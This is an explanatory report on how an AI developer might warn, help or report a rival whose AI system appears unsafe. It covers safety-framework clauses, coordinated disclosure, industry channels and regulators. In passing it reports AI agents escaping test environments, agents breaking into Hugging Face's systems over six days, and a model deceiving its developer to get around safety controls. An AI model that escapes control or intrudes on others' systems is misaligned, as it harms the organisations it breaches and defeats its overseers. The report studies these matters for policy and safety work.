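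A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress in a way that is likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one, so if AI systems normally became the equivalent of 9 times larger each year, they would have to become the equivalent of 81 times larger (9 × 9) in a year.

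On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that a day earlier Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model under Appendix A. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

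None of the scenarios covers a rival with weak safeguards, and such a rival can release Anthropic from a commitment. If Anthropic and four competitors all have highly capable models, and all four competitors can show that theirs are safe, Anthropic has to delay until it matches them. If one of the four cannot make a good safety argument, the "all competitors" condition fails, and Anthropic no longer has to delay to match even the other three. It would only have to try to copy their better safeguards where it could afford to.

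The two companies' commitments also differ when they lack information about rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival's are weaker, so it must keep its safeguards in place if it cannot find out. Anthropic's strongest commitments take effect only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and without that evidence it has no specific duty to delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement.

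Some of Anthropic's obligations don't depend on rivals. For example, it promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Since April, its policy has also made clear that it may pause even when no scenario applies, and version 3.4 says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Amodei, its chief executive, went further in his November essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the policy contains no such rule.

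The old clause's closest successor is in the rules for Risk Reports. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide, but if its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

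Anthropic's duty to press the government is now weaker. The company no longer promises to "invest significantly" in making the case to the US government. Instead, a Risk Report that relies on this argument must describe the steps Anthropic took to raise public awareness and encourage appropriate regulation, a requirement the company could presumably meet by reporting modest efforts. The policy also contains a general intention to advocate for industry-wide safety, and a narrower promise to share with policymakers its recommendations on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

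Anthropic has done more than this requires. Williams and Freund thought in March that its advocacy did not yet match its argument that only collective action could solve the problem. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

### Other developers

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had a framework but was not among them. The descriptions below cover the versions in force in October 2025.

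Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed this sentence in September but kept a narrower version of the idea. The company may adjust the level of security it recommends for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It reasons that securing one model achieves little if thieves can get an equivalent elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers seems to permit this kind of comparison for security, at least with models that anyone can download. Williams and colleagues thought it less clear whether a developer could use the same argument to relax other safeguards.

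Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, if Meta and a rival had equally dangerous models, Meta's might not count as critical because an attacker could use the rival's, and the rival could make the same argument about its own model. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the definition.

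Microsoft and Amazon also consider how much a model adds to what is already available. Microsoft's comparison explicitly includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon refers to public research and existing tools such as internet search, which might include other companies' models. Neither company says it will lower its safeguards because a rival has done so, but if similar models are already on the market, a new model may seem less dangerous and so need fewer safeguards.

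The following table compares the main clauses. A dash means that the clause has no such provision.

| Clause | Trigger | What it permits | What it requires | Must the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | – | Stop competing and start assisting | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lowering safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, stay more protective than the rival | Yes, with supporting information |
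| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk | Lowering required safeguards | Press the US government to regulate | It must acknowledge the overall risk from AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | Ending the delay if the lead disappears | Show that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying if needed | – |
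| Anthropic, version 3.4, careful competitors | All rivals with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments | – | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if needed | – |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, general upleveling | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Continuing without delay | Make a significant effort to match it | – |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, Risk Reports | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small | Going ahead | Compare itself with rivals and describe its advocacy | Yes, in a report that may have redactions |
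| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Adjusting the security level | – | – |
| Meta (February 2025) | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Rating the model below critical | – | – |
| Microsoft and Amazon (February 2025) | Existing tools already provide similar help | Counting only the additional help | – | – |

### What the clauses leave out

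None of the clauses in the table requires a developer to warn a rival whose system it believes is unsafe. The Charter comes closest, but it promises help to a rival that is already careful. The clauses also don't require the developer to report the rival to a regulator. Anthropic's 2025 version included a duty to involve the government, but the duty arose only if Anthropic lowered its own safeguards, and its purpose was to win support for regulation in general.

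Under these commitments, a developer's duty to explain itself to the public also arises from its own plans. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to share information showing that its safeguards were still better than the rival's, which would probably reveal something about the rival's weaknesses. If Anthropic relied on its competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, it would have to publish some comparison with them.

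If a developer discovers that a rival's chatbot gives detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, no clause in the table requires it to tell anyone, provided it keeps its own filters. If it responds by weakening them, it may have to confirm the facts, announce its decision and explain its reasoning.

The clauses don't prevent a developer from doing more than they require. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic urged other companies to search their test records, though Appendix A didn't require Anthropic to do this.

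## Should it warn the rival privately and offer help?

A private warning is usually the least risky step a developer can take about a rival's system, since a mistaken one does little harm. Only the rival can change the system, and it may not know about the fault. The safety frameworks don't require such warnings, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have written rules for reporting flaws they find in other people's software. Developers can use much of what those rules contain when warning a rival about an AI system.

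### How coordinated disclosure works

These rules follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. The usual steps are:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and starts to investigate.
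3. The finder sets a deadline, which normally runs from the date of the report.
4. The maker releases a fix, and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the details so that other people can check their own systems.

Without a deadline, a maker could acknowledge a private report and never fix the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products, gives makers 90 days. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits 30 days after the release before publishing the flaw, so that users can install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the maker asks for an extension and can deliver the fix within 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw against people, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

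Google has enforced the deadline against its largest competitors. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* describes how Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft's software in January 2015, before Microsoft had fixed it, and did the same to Apple less than two weeks later. The following month Google (2015) added the 14-day extension. It also promised to treat all makers equally and said flaws in its own Chrome and Android products faced the same deadline. An AI developer's warning will look less like an attack if it follows a rule the developer published in advance and also applies to itself.

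Makers can meet such deadlines, at least for software. By February 2015, they had fixed 154 flaws reported by Project Zero, 85% of them within 90 days. Among those reported since 1 October 2014, 95% were fixed within 90 days, which Google took as a sign that deadlines were working. But part of this improvement came from how the flaws were counted. A flaw reported after 1 October and fixed by February could not have taken much more than four months to fix, and slower repairs were not yet counted.

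In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the maker and product affected and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, argued that this would help companies that build on the flawed product without helping attackers, because the team would withhold all technical details. He also thought the mere existence of software flaws no longer alarmed people. An AI developer probably shouldn't copy this step, because announcing that a rival's model has an unspecified biological danger would alarm people and encourage some of them to look for the danger.

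OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publishing a flaw. OpenAI normally waits for the maker's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the maker has not acted diligently. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline until the end of 2026. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a fix comes out. Both companies wrote these policies for security flaws in software, and neither covers cases such as a rival's chatbot explaining how to make a poison.

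### Where AI differs from software

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by rewriting a few lines of code, but a developer may be unable to train a dangerous behaviour out of a model. The rival can block the exact prompts in the warning and leave the model just as likely to answer reworded versions, so the two companies need to agree on what counts as a fix. Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 80 of 100 test prompts. The rival has fixed very little if the model refuses all 100 after the repair but answers 70 of 100 new prompts on the same subject.

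A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, after releasing them. Anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards. A warning about such a model is therefore most valuable before release. Afterwards, the developer can stop offering new copies and warn the people who could block the harm in other ways, but existing copies will keep working.

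The same fault may also affect several companies, since some jailbreaks work on many models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the organisations receiving reports don't share them with other groups by default. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and outside coordinators. A company warning a rival about a jailbreak should test its own models first, then also warn outside coordinators and other developers whose models may be affected.

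Even a well-run warning system can produce more warnings than repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source software projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, about 12%, had been fixed. The rate may be low partly because many of the reports were recent. A large AI company should also do better than open-source projects, many of which are maintained by volunteers. But AI can now find flaws much faster than people fix them, so a developer that sends a rival hundreds of findings should say which few matter most.

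Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out requests for dangerous sequences, and researchers at Microsoft found a weakness in it. They privately warned DNA-synthesis companies and governments and helped develop a fix, which companies began to adopt before the researchers described the work in *Science* in October 2025. The updated software caught many more of the sequences that had previously slipped through, though not all. The researchers also kept the most sensitive material out of the article.

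The Microsoft team had some advantages that an AI developer may lack. It was not competing with the companies it warned, and they could update their screening software without giving up a product. But the case is a useful model for the last step of disclosure. A developer can disclose that a weakness existed, how long the repair took and how well it worked, without publishing instructions for exploiting it.

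### What the rival can do

A warning is more likely to succeed if it proposes something the rival can do that day. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five kinds of measure for a model that is already in use. A developer can:

- block particular users or groups;
- limit how much anyone can use the model;
- filter its answers or remove some of its features;
- forbid certain high-stakes uses;
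- shut the model down.

It can also roll back to an earlier version, if that version doesn't have the same fault.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. Software agents built on its model can now run without interruption, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, then spends several months identifying the culprits before it lifts the restriction. A rival that had noticed the agents first could have suggested the same limit, which is much easier to accept than a demand to withdraw the model.

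Some customers come to depend on a model, so withdrawing it can cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange substitutes for customers who provide essential services, and tell all customers in advance that their access may be restricted. They stress that these measures suit models that customers reach through the developer's own systems.

The warning should identify the system precisely. Longpre and colleagues note that customers can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, and that a fault may appear in only one of these. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know the model, its version, how the person who found the fault had accessed it, and that person's location, but most reporting forms had a field only for the model's name. If the fault is intermittent, the warning should also say how many attempts were made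 to produce it and how many succeeded.

Outsiders can't test a model that the rival uses only internally, so a warning about it will be vaguer. The useful measures also differ, and include disconnecting the model from the internet, taking away its passwords or stopping the test. If Hugging Face had known in July whose agents were inside its systems, a phone call to OpenAI might have been enough to stop them.

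### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest American developers already have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, and its members now also include Amazon and Meta. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* calls the sharing voluntary and restricts it to members. It covers:

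- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as people trying to break into or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of a model to act on its own.

Even before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. A developer would need something close to this to warn a rival privately.

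The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have used the channel to exchange security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says they also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) said that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not say which ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any member has used the channel to warn another that its product was unsafe, or how the other responded.

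The best-documented use of the Forum is to detect copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors that trained their own models on the answers of American ones. Copying can be a safety problem if the copy has the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also harms the copied companies commercially, so their cooperation against it doesn't show that they would share information that embarrassed one of them.

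The agreement limits what members can do with the information they receive. The May document lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. They don't include publicly criticising another member or reporting it to a regulator. These limits probably make companies more willing to share, and the Forum argues that sharing loses its value quickly when companies fear penalties or competitive harm. But a developer that learns of a rival's fault only through the Forum may be unable to do much if the rival ignores the problem. If it finds the fault through its own tests, it should record that it did so before using the channel.

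The agreement also leaves out xAI, Chinese developers and many of the companies that release open-weight models, and a worried developer may find some of them harder to approach than its fellow members. The Forum planned in February to try sharing with other frontier companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a wider system in which people who discover dangerous AI abilities report them to coordinators, who can alert government agencies and other AI companies. An outside coordinator could also pass on a warning without revealing which competitor sent it.

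### How British drug companies settle complaints

British pharmaceutical companies have a formal procedure for complaints against each other. The industry's code mainly covers how companies promote prescription medicines, and the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) handles alleged breaches. Before complaining to the PMCPA about a competitor, a company must try to settle the matter privately. The PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue* requires a senior manager from each side to take part in the last round of talks, and suggests that a medical director is often a good choice. The company can take its complaint to the PMCPA if the competitor refuses to talk, or agrees to withdraw something and then doesn't.

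This is a sensible way to organise a private stage. A junior employee can't bury the complaint, and each side knows what will happen if the talks fail. The authority also discourages weak complaints by charging for them. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, a company pays an administrative charge if the authority rules against it or if its own complaint fails.

Of the 262 complaints the authority received in 2025, 192 concerned pharmaceutical companies, and only ten of those came from a competitor. Nine of the ten went forward for a ruling, compared with half of the other 182. The sample is small, but the difference is consistent with competitors knowing the business well and private talks removing the weaker complaints. The figures don't include disputes that companies settled between themselves, so they can't show how often private talks work.

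The formal stage is slow. Among complaints received in 2024 that went forward, the authority found at least one breach in 58%, and *2025 Annual Report* (Fell, 2026) gives an average of 52 weeks to complete a case. The cases from 2025 that were complete by June 2026 had taken 34 weeks on average, but the 23 still open will raise that figure. In Medical Xpress (2024), Susan Bewley, a former chair of the campaign group HealthSense-UK, complained that cases were taking more than three times as long as two decades earlier and that the industry was marking its own homework.

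A year may be tolerable for a dispute about an advertisement, but an AI company could release and replace a model in that time. AI developers who copied the British procedure would need a much faster second stage, and they don't yet have a body to run one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its enforcement powers remain undefined. If the new body could hear complaints between members within days, a rival would be more likely to take a private warning seriously.

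### Offering help

A rival may accept that its system is unsafe but lack the people or tools to fix it. The simplest help is to share something that already exists, such as a set of test prompts or a filter that recognises requests for dangerous biological information. Sharing takes the helper little effort, but the rival still has to pay to run the filter, which a small company might struggle to afford.

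In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists deeper kinds of cooperation, including joint safety tests, exchanging accounts of accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety work. He thinks two companies can go further by cooperating directly than through the Forum, because they can make binding commitments and exchange technical expertise. But he warns that fear of competition law may deter them.

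A developer could also lend staff. Two or three engineers who have repaired a similar fault could save a rival weeks of work. But they would also see its unreleased models and research plans, which the rival would want to hide. An independent organisation can reduce this problem by employing the visiting engineers, or by receiving tools from one company and applying them at the other. METR and Apollo Research already have staff working inside frontier developers, although those staff evaluate models rather than repair them.

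The most drastic form of help is to stop competing and assist the rival. OpenAI's Charter promises this for a careful project that is close to building AGI. For a careless rival it would usually be a mistake, because managers who overrule their own safety staff can also overrule the engineers who join to help, however good they are. The offer would make more sense if the developer got some control in return, such as the right to delay a release.

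Competitors provided large-scale help on such terms when they rescued Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that had borrowed heavily and was close to collapse in September 1998. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main lenders and trading partners, and fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion in return for control and 90% ownership. The Federal Reserve contributed no money. The new owners then wound down the fund's positions gradually, which avoided a sudden sale that could have caused losses throughout the financial system.

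The fourteen firms acted out of self-interest, since many of them had lent to the fund or made similar investments and would have lost money directly if it collapsed. AI developers have a weaker version of this motive, because a disaster at one company could lead to public anger and strict laws that affect all of them. The hedge fund was also about to fail, so its managers had little choice but to accept. A careless AI company, however, may be growing fast and see no reason to give competitors a say in how it operates.

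### Does help make matters worse?

Critics can argue that helping a rival rewards carelessness. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million to develop, and a company thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a worried competitor will eventually give it one for free. The expected cost of waiting is then $10 million. If enough companies reason this way, the careful ones will pay for everyone's safety and have less money left to compete.

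Expensive help may give a careless rival an advantage over careful companies, so a developer has good reason to attach conditions to it. When Long-Term Capital Management was rescued, its founders kept only a small share of the fund, so other managers had little reason to envy them. An AI company could ask the rival to pay for the work, admit an outside evaluator or delay its next release. Cheap tools don't need the same conditions. If a developer gives the same filter to every company, the careless rival gains no advantage, and withholding the filter to punish it would mostly hurt the people whom the model might harm.

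Help may also speed up a reckless rival. A model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't damage customers' files is safer, but it is also easier to sell. If a safety problem was delaying the release, solving it removes the delay. Whether the help reduces total harm depends on how much more people use the model as a result. If a model causes 10 serious harms per million uses and people use it 100 million times a year, it causes 1,000 harms a year. If the help halves that rate, the total falls to 750 if use rises to 150 million, but rises to 1,500 if use rises to 300 million.

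The calculation is incomplete, because some of the new users would otherwise have used another company's model, which has risks of its own. But it suggests which help to give. Test results and misuse filters are fairly safe to share, since they do little to make a model more capable. A developer should be more reluctant to share methods for training more obedient agents, which could greatly improve the rival's product. It should be especially careful when the rival's worst problem is that its managers aren't cautious enough, because better tools won't change how they make decisions and may make them more confident.

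Warning the rival without offering help raises few of these worries, because the rival learns about a fault but gets almost nothing it could use to build a better model. The main danger is delay, since customers keep using an unsafe system while the two companies exchange messages, and a dishonest rival could use the time to delete records or prepare a public denial. The developer can limit the damage by preserving its evidence before sending the warning and keeping the private stage short.

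### When to stop waiting

Before sending the warning, a developer should decide how long it will wait for a response and tell the rival the deadline. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the deadline according to how the conversation goes or when its own products launch.

For software flaws, Anthropic waits 15 days for a first reply. If none comes, it aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator without pausing the publication deadline. Fifteen days seems reasonable for an AI fault that is unlikely to cause serious harm soon. For a serious misuse risk, two or three working days would be fairer, since a large AI company should be able to acknowledge a message much faster than a volunteer who maintains free software. The developer should try a second route, such as a senior executive, before it treats silence as refusal, in case the first message went to an inbox that nobody checks.

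When harm is already under way, even the seven-day rule is too slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, so a company that detected them on the first day and gave OpenAI a week to respond would still have been waiting when the attack ended. The developer should instead give the rival only hours to answer and warn the victim at the same time, since the victim can change its passwords without the rival's permission.

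A reply doesn't always mean the private stage should continue. If the rival disputes the finding, the two companies can ask an independent tester to repeat the experiment. The rival may also need more time for a difficult repair, and an extension is reasonable if it has already restricted the dangerous feature. But if it promises a temporary filter by Friday and hasn't added one by Monday, the developer has learned about as much as it would have from no reply. PMCPA's *Intercompany complaints* similarly treats a drug company's broken promise to a competitor as possible grounds for a formal complaint.

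## Should it notify a regulator?

A developer whose private warning has failed can take its evidence to a regulator. Regulators can demand records that the developer would never see, and some can order changes to a model. If the developer is wrong, a confidential report also does less damage than a public accusation. If two companies report the same rival, the regulator can compare their evidence, which lowers the risk of a false alarm without the companies having to discuss the rival with each other.

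As of December 2026, few public bodies have a clear procedure for handling one developer's report about another's system. Laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to report their own incidents. California's SB 53, for example, would require Anthropic to report that one of its models had escaped the company's control and injured someone. If Anthropic discovered that a Google model had done the same, it could tell the state, but SB 53 would not require it to.

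### California's reporting channel

SB 53 directed California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to create a channel for "a frontier developer or a member of the public" to report "critical safety incidents", according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The law doesn't restrict developers to incidents involving their own models, so a developer can apparently use the channel to report an incident involving a competitor's model. The sender has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved a model in internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the online portal and describes submissions as confidential.

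A frontier developer must report an incident involving its own models within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Read literally, this rule favors a competitor's report over a journalist's, because the competitor is usually a frontier developer too. The office might instead apply the duty only to developers' reports on their own models.

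The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. National Law Review summarises it as covering events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic harm at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is plainly dangerous, but a competitor may have no incident to report if nobody has used the instructions.

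California considered even the Hugging Face break-in below the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would close the gap the break-in revealed, but the new duty would still fall on the company that built the model.

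A developer that reports a competitor may never learn what happened to its report. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators' copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the state's first annual summary of incidents, which the law requires to be anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI found it unclear what consequences a report would have.

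In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way for the state to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage risks and then checking their claims. They think California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Competitors could supply some of that information.

### The attorney general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by opening an investigation in September, serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and suing the company on 16 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

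The suit relies on laws much older than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and its public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. It is asking for court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

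The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but the case suggests that a developer with evidence that a competitor's safety claims are misleading may do better to approach the attorney general than the Office of Emergency Services. If the competitor advertises that its agents cannot leave a test environment and the developer has records showing that they did, the state can investigate the false claim even if no one has died.

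A company that notifies a regulator should expect scrutiny of its own conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Federal investigators may also investigate several companies at once. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, was investigating OpenAI and other developers.

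### New York and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with incident-reporting laws for frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It will also create an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Like California's SB 53, it requires the company whose model was involved to report the incident.

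The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report their own serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models by demanding documents, testing a model itself or through independent experts, and requiring a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

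Under the Act, companies that build their own AI systems on a general-purpose model ("downstream providers") have a formal right to complain about that model. The complaint has to describe the facts, name the rules the model's maker has allegedly broken and explain why. A frontier developer normally builds on its own models, so it can rarely use this right against a rival, but the rival's customers can. If a developer found that a rival's model gave dangerous advice about drug doses, it could show the evidence to a medical software company that built its product on the model, and that company could complain. The complaint should disclose where the evidence came from.

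A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The panel's members must be independent of AI companies, so a developer cannot issue an alert itself. But the developer could give the panel a test to repeat, and an alert based on the panel's own results would carry more weight than a competitor's complaint.

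People and companies, including competitors, can also complain to national authorities about an AI system, such as a chatbot, that breaks the Act. This route is better suited to finished products than to the models underneath them. The rules for general-purpose models apply to models on the European market, so a dangerous prototype that a company keeps to itself may fall outside them.

### The testing institutes

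The United States and Britain have government bodies with the expertise to examine a rival's model. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department. Both rely mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation, and neither is a regulator that can order a company to withdraw a model.

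Even without legal powers, government AI safety institutes can be the best first recipients of a technical report. A consumer-protection lawyer may not be able to evaluate 50 chatbot transcripts, but these institutes employ people who can rerun the test, and they may already have access to the rival's model under a voluntary agreement. If the result holds up, the institute can raise it with the rival or inform other parts of government. A developer that needs a regulator to order the rival to act should also send its report to a body with legal powers.

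### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

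1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
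4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Duball reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs later said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

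All four layers concern a company's own models, and the accord doesn't provide a regulator to receive complaints. But if the companies carry out their commitments, a developer will have better places to send a warning about a rival's system. If the rival's managers ignore a private message about a faulty agent, the developer could write to the rival's independent board committee or outside auditor, whose job is to ask whether the company fixed known problems.

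The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These meetings could help a developer that is worried about xAI, which signed the accord but is outside the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Microsoft and Amazon are part of that agreement but did not sign the accord.

### The hotline with China

American developers can't expect federal or California regulators to inspect a laboratory in Beijing. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November. Officials from both countries had already discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree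 to open AI incident reporting channel*.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the channel. The American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

The channel connects governments, so a company would first have to convince its own government to use it. That takes time, and officials may have diplomatic reasons to soften a warning or hold it back. They would probably pass on evidence that a Chinese company's AI agents were spreading through American networks, but would be less likely to forward a report that a Chinese chatbot had a weak misuse filter.

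### Madoff and the competitor who warned the SEC

A regulator with strong powers may still fail to act on a good warning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could demand records, question people under oath and stop a fraud. A man who first noticed Bernard Madoff's fraud while working for a competitor spent more than eight years trying to persuade the SEC to use these powers against Madoff.

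Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. He also managed money for wealthy people and investment funds, and reported small, steady gains almost every month. He was actually running a Ponzi scheme, using new investors' money to pay earlier ones.

Harry Markopolos worked at Rampart Investment Management, a Boston firm that traded options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Around the end of 1999, his employers asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns. He tried to reproduce them using Madoff's stated strategy of owning shares in large American companies and limiting losses with options on a stock index. He soon concluded that the returns were impossible.

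The simplest problem was that, by Markopolos's calculations, Madoff needed more option contracts than existed. If the index stood at 600, one standard contract would cover $60,000 of shares, so protecting $10 billion would take about 167,000 contracts. Trading privately with banks would not have solved this, because the banks would have had to protect themselves in the same public market, and traders would have noticed. Madoff's results also barely moved with the shares he supposedly owned.

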